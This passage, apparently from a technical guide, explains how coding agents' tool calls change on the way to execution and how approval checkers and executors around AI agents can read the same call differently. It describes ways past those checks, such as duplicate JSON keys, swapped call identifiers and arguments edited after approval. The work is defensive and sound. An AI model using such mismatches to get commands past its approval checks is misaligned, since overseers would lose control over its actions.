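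ShellCheck, which checks shell scripts for mistakes, flagged only 34.6 percent of the replies that failed solely because of the added parser. Most of the others were correct commands before the wrapper changed them. A checker that examines the model's text can therefore approve a correct command while the shell runs a different one.

Exit codes are also a poor guide to whether a command worked. A program normally returns zero when it succeeds and another number when it fails. In separate runs without the added parser, Li and colleagues compared plain replies with commands from the providers' own shell tools, on two sets of system utilities. Depending on the combination of reply type and utility set, 23.4 to 47.0 percent of the failing runs returned zero even though the final state was wrong. After an important command, the application should inspect whichever file or record the command was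 supposed to change.

### Changed commands in everyday use

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues looked for changed commands in ordinary work. They define intent-execution correspondence as a match between the action a program executes and the action the model's call denotes. "Intent" here means the call's meaning under the tool's description, whether or not the user wanted that action.

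The main sample contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex over 11 weeks. All six worked on Windows, where the agents ran commands through Git Bash (a Windows version of Bash) or Windows PowerShell 5.1. A separate sample comes from nine developers who shared a Linux computer.

Running old commands again would have been unsafe, since some of them delete or send things. Yang and colleagues instead kept each agent's way of starting a command but replaced the last program with a "witness" that only reports what it received. For Bash, which can load a file before it runs a command, they used a file that recorded the command and ended the process before Bash reached it. For other programs, they substituted a small program that printed its argument list.

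They divided the path into five stages:

1. The agent's software encodes the call.
2. A wrapper hands the command to a shell.
3. The shell parses it.
4. The operating system passes the arguments to a program.
5. That program parses its arguments.

At each stage they used the receiving program's own parser to compare what arrived with what the model had sent, because two different texts can mean the same thing to a shell. Two people also judged a sample of pairs of sent and received texts. The parser-based comparison matched their judgment on all 115 pairs where they agreed with each other, but a plain text comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 unchanged pairs.

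Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 32,259 calls, or about 2.8 percent. All of them were among the 7,491 "exposed" calls, which contained a pair of backslashes, a heredoc (a block of text embedded in a shell command) or at least 1,000 characters. The tool changed 12.0 percent of these exposed calls.

Git Bash merged pairs of backslashes into single ones and cut off arguments after about 8,000 characters. The truncated commands failed with an error. Before the team installed a repair, 663 calls ran with merged backslashes, and 535 of them did the wrong thing with no error reported.

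The 12.0 percent rate is for Windows and should not be applied to other platforms. On Linux, all 4,012 calls from the nine developers arrived as written, because both agents passed the whole command to the shell as a single argument. Linux commands changed only in systems that first handled the text another way, such as by typing it into an interactive Bash session, where an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. The rate also varied widely within Windows. In further sessions from two developers outside the company, only 7 of 657 exposed Windows calls changed.

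When a changed command does produce an error, the error points to the wrong cause. Of 426 calls in the main sample that failed with a Bash or Python parse error, Yang and colleagues traced 306 to the execution path and 84 to mistakes by the model. The remaining 36 failed in a further interpreter that the command had started. All 306 path errors were reported to the agents as errors in their own text. The agents recovered from 162 by retrying, which took two to eight steps, and never recovered from the other 144.

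Yang and colleagues then built a repair called INTACT and tested it on pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text. They selected 173 pairs in which a model had passed the harmless version and failed the difficult one after a call changed on the way. When they replayed the same recorded actions with a repaired path, 137 of the 173 (79.2 percent) passed. As a control, they applied the repair to 187 failed pairs in which no call had changed, and none passed. In most of the 36 pairs that still failed, either the failure had occurred at an unchanged action or the model had given up after a misleading error.

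INTACT sends the command by a route that the faulty stage does not parse, such as a file, an argument list, standard input or an encoded argument. If no route can carry the command unchanged, INTACT refuses the call and tells the model why. One faulty stage is cmd.exe, the older Windows command interpreter, which ends a command at its first line break. In Qwen Code, another coding agent, 30 of 31 multi-line commands sent through cmd.exe ran as an empty program.

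One repair may not be enough. On one path, both the wrapper and the handover to the program changed the text. Repairing the handover alone recovered none of the 69 failures, repairing the wrapper alone recovered 31, and repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who sees some improvement after the first repair should therefore test the whole path again.

### Removing the command string

The remedies differ in which parsers they remove.

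| Remedy | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tool | The command string | The model gives a wrong value, or the executor builds a string from the right one |
| Argument list | The shell | The program misreads its arguments, or Windows software joins them incorrectly |
| File or standard input | Extra parsers in front of the shell | The script itself is wrong, or a later handover changes it |
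| Small command subset | Shell syntax that the checker cannot parse | An allowed program has arguments with unexpected effects |

A typed tool gives each part of an action its own field. Instead of writing a shell command, the model calls `delete_file` with `{"name": "old drafts"}`, and the executor passes that name to the operating system's delete function. The checker can compare the name with a list of protected files without parsing shell syntax.

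Typed tools do not guarantee correct values. Li and colleagues gave two models 18 tasks each, and the models passed 25 of 36 attempts with typed operations and 35 of 36 with ordinary Bash. Most of the failures left a wrong final state, often because the model had copied the markers around a text in the instructions into the text itself. A clearer task description might have prevented those errors, and the trial is too small to rank the two approaches. Still, the errors show why typed tools need to be tested with awkward text, as shell tools do.

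An argument list suits tools that have to start other programs. For the file with a space in its name, the executor can pass this list to the operating system without a shell:

```
["rm", "--", "old drafts"]
```

The name stays in one piece because no program splits it at spaces. `rm` treats everything after the item `--` as a file name, which matters if a name begins with a dash. Without a shell, however, the executor has to provide any pipes, wildcards or redirection itself. The list also offers no protection if its first item is an interpreter, since `["bash", "-c", "..."]` runs a shell again.

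On Windows, a program usually receives one command line and splits it into arguments itself. The software that starts the program therefore has to join the arguments into one line with the right quoting, which Windows PowerShell 5.1 does not always do. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the JavaScript code `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. In the production sessions, PowerShell changed 297 of 4,491 exposed calls in ways like this, and 127 of these reached the program with the wrong number of arguments. Developers can check for such changes with a program that prints its arguments.

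For SQL, the counterpart of an argument list is a query with parameters:

```
SELECT id FROM files WHERE name = ?
```

The executor sends the name separately from the query, so the database never parses it as SQL. Parameters can stand for values but not for table names, which the executor should choose from a fixed list. One SQLite tool server that Yang and colleagues tested described a nonexistent table and reported success when a table name needed quoting.

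If the model has to write whole queries, the checker needs a parser that matches the exact database and its settings, because SQL dialects differ. Standard SQL uses double quotes around table and column names, while MySQL by default treats text in double quotes as a string. A database account that can only read the permitted tables is a useful second safeguard.

### Delivering a script unchanged

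When a task needs a script with loops, pipes or many lines, the executor can write the script to a file and have the shell run it, so no wrapper has to quote the script's contents. AutoGen, a framework for building agents, runs generated code this way, according to a survey of six agent systems by Li and colleagues.

Running all 448 stored replies from the main experiment as temporary scripts gave the same results as direct execution. The 292 commands that had failed only because of the added parser now worked, while the 33 that had failed under direct execution still failed. Correct escaping in the wrapper worked equally well, so a developer who controls the wrapper can use either method. A script file is more useful when someone else controls part of the route a command takes, for example on a remote computer.

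Putting a script in a file protects it only until the shell reads the file. Yang and colleagues tested a temporary file on one PowerShell path, and it fixed none of the 48 failures that their full repair fixed, because PowerShell still changed the arguments when it started other programs. In Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows, the fault occurred before the shell read the script, so their file-based repair prevented the changes. It added a median of 4 milliseconds per call.

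The executor can also send the script through standard input, the channel from which a program reads incoming text. This avoids creating a file, but a command in the script that also reads standard input may consume the rest of the script. The executor can also use standard input for large texts that a command only has to process, such as the contents of a README, so that the command stays short and needs no unusual quoting.

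Both methods can hide the command from a checker. A rule applied to `bash task.sh` can match the file name but not the commands in the script. The checker has to examine the script's contents, and the file must not change after approval (see the next section). With INTACT's version for Claude Code, the agent's permission rules still check the original call, and only the way the command is delivered afterwards changes.

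Telling the model about the path is a weaker remedy. It helped the strongest models in *QuoteBench*, but when Yang and colleagues tried it with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older and smaller model, the number of task pairs passed on one path fell from 50 to 36. Once told about the path, the model joined its commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 does not accept.

### A subset that the checker can parse

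Coding agents still need general shell access, but users don't want to approve every directory listing, so the agents' makers let some commands run automatically and block or ask the user about the rest. Google's *Policy engine* describes rules for Gemini CLI that allow a call, deny it or ask the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for the company's own engineers. Common harmless commands need no approval, while rules can block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them.

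Approval checks and shells have often interpreted the same command differently. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about shell commands that got past a coding agent's approval check. Of these, 113 were for a single open-source agent.

A checker can reduce this risk by interpreting only a small part of the shell language. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for an experimental feature of Codex, defines such a subset. The rules determine which commands may run outside the sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts a program's access to files and the network. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then compares each command's argument list with the rules and applies the strictest result to the whole script.

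A rule that allows `git add` lets Codex approve `git add notes.txt`, but not a script that adds the file and then deletes a folder. If the script contains a variable, wildcard, redirection, substitution or loop, Codex does not split it into separate commands. It treats the entire script as one argument of `bash`, which a rule for `git add` cannot match.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a larger subset. A compound command runs without a prompt only if each part is allowed to run without one. In `git status && npm test`, `git status` is on a built-in list of read-only commands, so the user has to approve only `npm test`. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

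Splitting commands correctly is not enough, because an argument can change what a program does. The built-in list includes `find`, for example, but Claude Code requires approval to run it with `-delete`, which deletes the files it finds. Each program has its own syntax for arguments, and the checker has to identify which arguments write files or start other programs. Anthropic warns in its documentation that patterns on arguments are fragile. For instance, a rule that permits `curl` for addresses starting with `http://github.com/` does not cover the same site under `https`. Anthropic also states that a Bash rule is not a security boundary around a program, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold.

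A checker that accepts less shell syntax sends more harmless commands to people for approval. Li tested eight agents' checkers on 161 ordinary commands that only read data and 316 that do more, under a policy that should allow only reading. Codex sent 23 percent of the harmless commands to a person and wrongly allowed 2 of the 316 others. Gemini CLI sent about 4 percent to a person and wrongly allowed 39. But strictness does not fully determine the outcome, since Roo Code did better than Gemini CLI on both measures, sending about 2 percent to a person and wrongly allowing 12. A developer can reduce interruptions more safely by offering typed tools for the commands that people keep approving than by accepting more shell syntax.

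For the file manager, a subset for looking at files could be as small as this:

```
Script  → Command (" && " Command)*
Command → Program (" " Word)*
Program → "ls" | "wc" | "cat"
Word    → one or more letters, digits, ".", "_", "/" or "-"
```

Every script in this language has one parse tree, because a word cannot contain a space or an ampersand. The allowed characters also need no escaping in a JSON string or between double quotes in Bash, so the wrapper from *QuoteBench* would not change these commands. The greeting in Python and any command with a file name like `old drafts` fall outside the subset. The tool can refuse such commands with an error message that names the typed alternative, or ask a person. For each of the three programs, the checker still needs a list of the accepted options and the folders the program may read.

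## Making the checker and the executor use the same parse

Even if the checker can parse every command it approves, the executor may parse the text again and get a different result. A system can avoid this by parsing the model's text once and having both programs work from that parse.

### Recognise first, then act

Language-theoretic security treats a program's input as a formal language and the code that reads it as a recogniser for that language. The work of Sassaman and colleagues implies that a program should recognise the whole input before acting on any part of it, and that programs that have to agree on a message should not interpret it independently.

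Suppose the file manager accepts several commands on one line, and the model's output stops early:

```
delete drafts; delete all except
```

A program that runs each command as it reads it will delete the drafts before reporting a syntax error. Parsing the whole line first lets the program reject the line without deleting anything.

Two separate parsers are safe if someone has proved them equivalent, but such a proof is rarely practical. It is unnecessary if the checker and the executor share one parse.

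### Four ways to connect the two programs

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check the text and forward it unchanged | The checker's reading is acceptable | The executor reads the text differently |
| Parse with two parsers and require agreement | Those two parsers agree on this text | The executor uses another parser, version or setting |
| Parse once and pass the object within one process | Both programs start from the same values | Other code changes the object after the check |
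| Parse once, write canonical bytes, authenticate and send them | The executor receives the values that the checker approved | Someone steals the key, or the executor accepts calls without checking it |

Forwarding the text is convenient because the executor needs no changes. A stricter checker does not fix this design, because the executor can still parse the text differently even when the checker finds it valid. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz attacked several of these designs, only a shared parse withstood every attack, as the next section describes.

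Requiring two parsers to agree helps if one is the executor's own parser, with the same version and settings, and if the comparison covers the parsed values as well as whether each parser accepts the text. The checker's team then has to update its copy of the parser whenever the executor changes. Even when the parsers agree, a rule that searches the undecoded text can miss a word written with escapes, because the search doesn't decode them.

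Passing one object within a process is the simplest sound design, provided nothing can change it after the check. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited how ten agent runtimes pause for approval. They could measure whether the approved arguments stayed fixed in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept them fixed, one did so partly, and four did not. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed. In CrewAI, a later function could change arguments that an earlier one had approved. A developer can prevent this by making the object read-only, or by storing a private copy at the check and running only that copy.

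A shared object can still contain unparsed text. In the survey of deployed tools by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 24 tools took a string containing JSON, which their servers parsed later. The tools' descriptions mentioned this, but none of their schemas marked it, so a checker that relies on the schema would treat the JSON as ordinary text. The schema should mark such fields, and the checker should parse them too.

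### A call in canonical form

If the checker and the executor run in separate processes, the approved object has to become bytes again, and the executor has to parse them. This parse is harmless only if the bytes leave no choices open. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published in 2020 as RFC 8785, gives each JSON value one spelling:

- It puts no spaces or line breaks between symbols.
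- It sorts the names in every object by their character codes, and keeps the order of arrays.
- It escapes only the characters that JSON requires, and each of them in one way.
- It writes numbers as JavaScript does, so `10.0` and `1e1` both become `10`.
- It encodes the result in UTF-8.

JCS accepts only I-JSON, so the parser has to reject repeated names beforehand.

Suppose the file manager has a tool called `delete_files`. Its schema declares a label to delete, a limit on the number of files, and `keep_signed`, which is true by default. A gateway that contains the checker receives arguments with an escape, an unusual number and an undeclared field:

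```
Received    {"limit": 10.0, "delete": "dr\u0061fts", "include_archive": true}

1. Parse    {"limit": 10, "delete": "drafts", "include_archive": true}
2. Drop     {"limit": 10, "delete": "drafts"}
3. Fill     {"limit": 10, "delete": "drafts", "keep_signed": true}
4. JCS      {"delete":"drafts","keep_signed":true,"limit":10}
```

The gateway holds the results of the first three steps in memory; they appear here as JSON only for readability. The checker applies its rules after step 3, when the object contains exactly the values that the executor will use. Step 4 produces 49 bytes, one for each character.

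In step 5, the gateway puts these arguments into a larger object with the tool's name, a unique call identifier and an expiry time, and applies JCS to the whole:

```
{"args":{"delete":"drafts","keep_signed":true,"limit":10},"call_id":"c-71","expires":"2026-10-07T12:05:00Z","tool":"delete_files"}
```

In step 6, it computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on the message and on a secret key. The gateway and the executor share the key, and the agent does not have it:

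```
tag = HMAC-SHA-256(key, the bytes from step 5)        32 bytes
```

The gateway sends the bytes and the tag. The executor then does the following:

1. It computes the tag again from the exact bytes it received, and refuses the call if the two tags differ.
2. It parses the bytes and checks the tool's name and the expiry time.
3. It marks `c-71` as used, or refuses the call if it has seen that identifier before.
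4. It runs the tool with the parsed values.

The executor must refuse every call without a valid tag, or an agent that can reach the tool directly can skip the checker. It must also mark the identifier as used, in a single database operation, before it runs the call. Otherwise two copies of the call that arrive together could both run.

The identifier ties the approval to one call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe a model that requests a read and a deletion together. If the checker matches calls by position and the executor matches them by identifier, swapped identifiers can lead the executor to run the deletion under the read's approval. Their design also authenticates each result together with its call identifier, so that nobody can pass off one call's result as another's.

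The identifier belongs inside the JSON. If a program joined the identifier directly to the limit, `c-7` with a limit of 10 and `c-71` with a limit of 0 would both produce `c-710`, and the same tag would be valid for both. Kodathala and colleagues also avoid this ambiguity by encoding everything an approval covers as one canonical object.

Dropping undeclared fields keeps the two programs in agreement, but it can change what the call does. Losing `include_archive` narrows the deletion, while losing a field such as `older_than_days` would widen it to include recent drafts. Rejecting the call is safer when the model can try again. Kodathala and colleagues reject such calls, and so does *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), a system for authorising agents' actions.

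Custom canonical forms can introduce new faults. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, writes decimal fractions in Python's style instead of the JCS style. Three of their five sample numbers would therefore have produced a different hash in a checking program written in another language. Such a mismatch leads to a refused call rather than a wrong one, and using whole numbers or strings avoids it.

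Cleaning up values is riskier. Fatmi (2026) describes *Faramesh*, an authorisation layer for agents, and gives an example in which an email body of "ok" and one of "ok" followed by a space have the same canonical form. The space hardly matters in an email, but on Linux `notes` and `notes` followed by a space are different files, so a canonical form should leave the contents of strings unchanged.

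### Why a hash of the original text does not help

A hash is a short fingerprint of some bytes, and a different text almost certainly has a different hash. A developer might therefore store the hash of the approved text and have the executor compare it with the text it receives. Suppose that text is:

```
{"delete": "drafts", "delete": "all"}
```

If the checker keeps the first copy of `delete` and the executor keeps the last, the checker approves the removal of the drafts and the executor deletes everything. Comparing hashes doesn't catch this, because both programs hash the same bytes. A matching hash proves that nobody altered the text on the way, but not that both programs parsed it the same way. A MAC over the original text has the same weakness.

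Hashing the original can also reject legitimate calls. `{"limit": 10}` and `{"limit":10}` mean the same thing but have different hashes, so an approval fails if a gateway removes the space. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) requires a canonical encoding before hashing because equivalent requests can differ in their bytes.

A hash of the canonical form works if the executor also runs the canonical call. ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, stores the approved call along with the SHA-256 hash of its JCS form. After approval, it runs the stored call and refuses any arguments from the agent that have a different hash. In scripted tests, ASU blocked all swapped arguments and reused approvals, while approvals that covered only a run or a session let them through every time.

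ASU has the user's phone sign each approval with a private key. In a formal analysis, replacing the signature with a shared-key MAC removed only one property, the ability to prove to an outsider who had approved the call, because either holder of the shared key could have produced the MAC. A MAC is therefore enough between two programs run by the same organisation, but a payment that the customer may later dispute needs a signature.

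### What the names refer to

Canonical bytes fix the word `drafts` but not which files it refers to. If someone labels file 4 as a draft after the check, the executor receives the same bytes and a valid tag but deletes three files instead of two. The gateway can prevent this by looking up the label before the check and listing the file IDs in the call, as `"files":["9","10"]`. If the files' contents also matter, it can add a version number or a hash for each file.

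Deployment systems have the same problem on a larger scale. An approver may see one workflow file, but the run also reads scripts and settings from other files. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the history of 20 public software projects and found 542 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered a file the approved run reads. In 296 of them, or 54.6 percent, the approved file stayed the same. One project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6 percent. These were ordinary edits, but in one project, changing a single line in a settings file reduced the number of human approvals needed for high-risk changes from one to zero.

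The cleanest remedy is to approve a specific commit and run only that commit. If a standing approval has to stay valid after unrelated edits, it should cover every file the run reads. Such an approval would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten.

The agent is a poor source for that list of files. When Hossen asked two coding agents to choose the files and hash them, 61 of 62 hashes were correct, but 16 runs on one deployment produced five different sets of files. Two of those runs left out every file that defined what the deployment would create. The checker should compute the hash itself and take the list from the deployment tool's record or from a list that the project maintains and reviews.

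### When the world changes after approval

A state-bound approval is valid only while certain facts stay the same. The file manager's call could include the folder's version number, `"folder_version":57`, and the executor would delete the files only if the folder were still at version 57. The executor has to test the version and delete the files in one transaction, because another program could otherwise change the folder between the two steps.

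Several systems from 2026 run their last check just before the action. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a gate puts the proposed action into canonical form, confirms that this same action is authorized, and uses up a one-time permission before running it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system for web browser agents. The system records the recipient and amount when the user approves a payment, then compares them with the outgoing request, since the web page could have changed a hidden field after the click.

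AID-Guard compares the exact request and the current state at the moment of action. If an email service stops responding after receiving a request, the message may or may not have gone out, and a second attempt could send it twice. AID-Guard therefore keeps the approval reserved until the service confirms an outcome. It allows a replacement only if the service both confirms that nothing happened and blocks late delivery of the original request.

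Tong and colleagues report that AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks by a fully compromised agent and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. In 80 trials of cancellation, competing requests and crash recovery with two commercial services, no action happened twice. The strictest setting required each action to match an exact approved list. This reduced agents' completion rate on harmless tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points, because an agent often cannot know every detail of its task in advance.

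An action can also have effects that appear nowhere in the call. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an approved update marks an invoice as paid, but a rule inside the database also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state and to a single use. It runs the update in an open transaction, compares the actual changes with the approved ones, and commits only if they match.

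On three database tasks, hidden rules added a write, removed a row or altered a value in 27 runs. Ordinary execution and a rule-based system that checked only the calls both committed all 27 wrong results. EffectMatch rejected every one and still completed the nine normal runs. On 206 business tasks, it kept all 618 correct results and committed no incorrect ones. The approved results in this larger test came from earlier correct runs, so the test shows that the comparison works but not that an application can easily specify the right result beforehand.

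The check added a median of about 1 millisecond to the business tasks that Zhang and colleagues timed. The check depends on a database that can hold changes back. If a remote service acts immediately, EffectMatch can only detect a mismatch afterwards and stop any dependent steps.

### What a person approves

A human approver sees a rendering of the call, so two different calls must never look the same, a requirement much like unique parsing. Kodathala and colleagues tested an MCP feature that lets a tool server ask the user to confirm something. The server writes the message, and in their test it sent identical requests for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another.

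Their own gateway builds the approval card from the canonical call. It puts quotation marks around strings, so the word "true" and the value `true` look different. It also shows invisible characters and lists every recipient in the title. The agent's explanation appears separately, labeled as untrusted. For the file manager, such a card would name files 9 and 10, whatever the agent had written about tidying up.

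Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers on 23 attacks. The models refused 30 percent of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 percent when they saw the card. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests when they saw the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those objections, the figure would have been about 2 percent.

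No people took part, so the results do not show how often a person would notice an attack. The benefit also depends on the approver reading the card. In a simulation, approvers who believed the agent's explanation let through 54 percent of attacks even with the card on screen, and 5 percent when the explanation was removed.

Showing people the raw JSON is no substitute because, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, a repeated name or an escaped letter is easy to overlook.

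### When a simpler arrangement is enough

If the checker and the tool run in one process, the developer can pass a read-only object between them and leave out both JCS and the MAC. If a person may take hours to approve a call, the system can save the complete call and resume from the saved copy, as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes. The agent should not be able to edit that copy.

Two processes with a direct, encrypted connection may not need a separate MAC either, if the executor accepts calls only from the checker. They still need canonical arguments and one-time call identifiers. The MAC is necessary when the call passes through a queue, proxy or gateway that could change it.

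A third-party tool server usually won't verify a MAC. Sending it canonical arguments is still worthwhile because they contain no repeated names, needless escapes or missing defaults. Forwarding the original text is acceptable for harmless searches if the executor's account can read only public data and can't change anything.

A second device for approvals may also be unnecessary. ASU's phone approval and a trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same results in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But Kodathala and colleagues did not tamper with the computer's display in these tests, and a phone would help against an attacker who could do so.

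Speed is rarely a reason to choose the weaker design. ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval, excluding network delays and the time a person takes to decide. The larger burden is changing an executor to verify calls and record which identifiers it has used.

### What to log

A log that contains only the checker's reading of a call can hide a mismatch with the executor's. In the attacks that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built, the log showed a harmless, approved call, but the executor had run a different one. Logging both readings under the same call identifier exposes the difference, but only after the call has run.

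| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The original bytes from the model | Finding repeated names, escapes and dropped fields |
| The canonical call that the checker approved | Establishing what the approval covered |
| The decision, with the versions of the policy, the schema and the relevant state | Repeating the decision later |
| The bytes that the executor received and the values it used | Detecting a mismatch |
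| The outcome, or a note that it is unknown | Deciding whether a retry is safe |

Fatmi includes the hash of the previous record in each new record, so changing an old record breaks the chain of hashes. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so Kodathala and colleagues also use a secret key, which people who can edit the log should not have.

The executor should record the call before it acts and the outcome immediately afterwards. A crash can still fall between the action and the second record. Zhang and colleagues forced such a crash in 90 runs. Each run had saved the correct result, but the programs that took over had no record of it and held back all further work. Holding back is the right default, because a missing record does not prove that nothing happened, and resending a payment on that assumption could make it go through twice.

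## Testing whether two programs read the same command

A developer can find mismatches between the checker and the executor before launch by giving both programs the same bytes and comparing the values they read. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require working out the correct values for each input, because any difference between the two programs' results shows a problem.

The test is worth running even if the system has a shared parse. An executor in another process still has to parse the canonical bytes, and a third-party tool server may use a parser the developer has never seen.

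### Where the method comes from

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers by generating random C programs and giving each one to several compilers. If the results differed, at least one compiler might have a bug. Developers often dismissed the findings by saying that nobody would write such a program. That objection is weaker for a checker, which also has to handle calls written to get past it.

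In 2014, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues applied the method to website certificates in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. They collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet, recombined and altered the parts to make 8,127,600 artificial ones, and gave these to eight software libraries that decide whether a certificate is valid. The libraries disagreed in 208 different patterns, which came from 15 underlying errors.

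Web servers have a problem similar to that of a checker and an executor, because a gateway often filters requests before another server acts on them. *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 100 parsing bugs in popular web servers. Developers fixed 68 of them, and the researchers judged 39 to be exploitable. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies the method to pickle, Python's format for stored objects, where a scanner looks for malicious content before another program loads the file.

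JSON parsers have done badly in these tests. Nicolas Seriot tested more than 30 parsers, and no two handled every document the same way (The Register, *Run a JSON file through multiple parsers and you'll get different results*, 2016). *The Behavioral Diversity of Java JSON Libraries* (Harrand, Durieux and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 Java libraries.

*Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 parsers written in five languages. In 24 hours, the tests found 29,266 inputs that at least two parsers read differently. Only 29 of the 231 possible pairs of parsers showed no difference. Eight parsers in C, C++ and Java all matched one another and made up 28 of those pairs, so a shared programming language is a poor guide to agreement. The other pair was the Chrome and Firefox parsers.

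For tool calls, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found in November 2026 that 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers disagreed on some input. Of the defences they tried against crafted calls, only sharing one parse between the programs worked.

### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every component that parses the call or writes it out again.
2. Fix the version and settings of each component.
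3. Give each component the same bytes through the code that runs in production.
4. Convert what each component read into typed values.
5. Compare the components in pairs, and sort each result into agreement, different values, or acceptance by only one.

The list of programs that read the command may include the server's tool parser, the provider's API, a gateway, the SDK, the agent framework, the checker, a schema validator, a program that fills in defaults, and the executor. The developer can check whether the list is complete by sending one call through the system and saving the bytes at every handover. If an argument contains a shell command, the developer also has to trace that command through the shell.

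Settings matter as much as versions, since the same library can read the same text differently under different options. McKeeman calls flags, configuration files and environment variables "forgotten inputs". In his team's first test with randomly generated compiler flags, a compiler could not compile its own header files. Developers can't pin the version of a hosted API, so those test results should be dated and the tests repeated regularly.

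Calling a parsing library directly from a test script is easier than starting the real server, but it can miss a fault because the application may change the text before parsing it or try another parser after an error. A better method, like the one Yang and colleagues used for shell commands, is to run the deployed server and replace only the tool's function with one that reports its arguments.

The report should also distinguish a rejection from a crash or a timeout, because some systems treat a checker's crash as approval. It should record the reason for each rejection too. Brubaker and colleagues found that one library, given a certificate that was both expired and from an untrusted issuer, reported only that it had expired, a warning users often ignore. In an agent, the equivalent mistake leads the model to correct the wrong part of its call.

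### Why comparing strings misleads

The simplest test is to print what each program read and check whether the two texts match. This test reports false differences when the programs print the same values with different spacing, escapes or field order. It also misses real differences. If the checker reads the number 12 and the executor reads the string "12", both may print `limit=12`. A missing field and a field containing `null` may both print as a blank.

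A developer might pass both programs' outputs through another parser to put them into a standard form before comparing them. But any fault in that parser can then affect the result. If it rounds large integers, for example, two different file IDs can come out equal. Möller and colleagues instead took a majority vote among three parsers, which they chose because their results matched those of all 22. A difference still goes unnoticed if at least two of the three make the same mistake.

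Kallus and colleagues criticise T-Reqs, an earlier tool for testing web gateways, because it used a separate program to parse the requests that a gateway forwarded. That program could parse a request differently from the gateway, so the result did not show how the gateway had parsed it.

In the HTTP Garden, each web server runs a small program that reports the fields the server parsed. The reports use Base64, which writes any sequence of bytes in ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, so unusual characters can't corrupt the report. For gateways, another program returns the exact bytes the gateway forwarded, so the tester can see what the gateway changed.

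The same arrangement suits tool calls. The replacement function writes down each argument with its type:

```
Checker     limit: integer, 12     keep_signed: missing
Executor    limit: string, 12      keep_signed: boolean, false
```

The comparison program then only has to check whether two records are equal. It should ignore the order of fields but not the order of items in a list, and it should compare numbers exactly.

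If the executor reports only which files a command selected, two different trees may give the same result by chance. In the file manager's folder, for instance, no file is both signed and a draft, so two readings that differ only on such files give the same result there. A test folder should have one file for every possible combination of labels. Then any two readings that could select different files in some folder will select different files in this one.

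### Where the inputs come from

Random characters make poor tests because almost every parser rejects them at once. McKeeman's team tested C compilers with inputs at seven levels, from random characters to programs that resembled real ones. They generated programs from a grammar that gave each rule a probability, then altered some by adding or deleting a character or word. Each level reached parts of the compilers that the level below rarely reached.

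For the file manager, the levels might be well-formed JSON, JSON that fits the schema, and calls that name labels in the test folder. A generator should also make calls that narrowly fail to fit the schema, for example by leaving out an optional field. If the designer has already searched a command grammar for ambiguity up to some length, they can run the strings from that search through both programs.

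Conformance suites are collections of test files with expected results. The *JSON Parsing Test Suite* labels each file in its parsing tests as one that a parser must accept, must reject, or may either accept or reject. A separate folder contains texts that parsers may accept but interpret differently, such as huge numbers. The files in that folder and the optional parsing tests are the most useful for comparing a checker with an executor, because two parsers can pass every compulsory test and still disagree on these files. The JSON Schema project publishes a similar suite for validators. It tests whether a value is valid, so a developer still has to test separately whether each program fills in defaults.

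Recorded production calls show what the model normally writes. The system has to save them before the first parser runs, because parsing and rewriting may remove a repeated name or an escape. If the calls contain private data, the replacement text should keep the same length and kinds of characters. For instance, a name with an accent should not become "user1".

A round-trip test parses a call, writes it out, and parses the result:

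```
original text → values → new text → values again
```

The two sets of values should be equal. Möller and colleagues found that ccan, a C library, wrote one control character in a form that it could not read back. By default, another library, gson, leaves out fields whose value is `null`. Its developers document this behaviour, but a later program may give the missing field a default value. Every component that rewrites calls should therefore pass this test, and the next component in the chain should also read the new text.

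Two parsers can both pass a round-trip test and still read the same command differently. If a name is repeated, one parser might keep the first copy and the other the last. Each then writes out only the copy it kept and reads that copy back unchanged.

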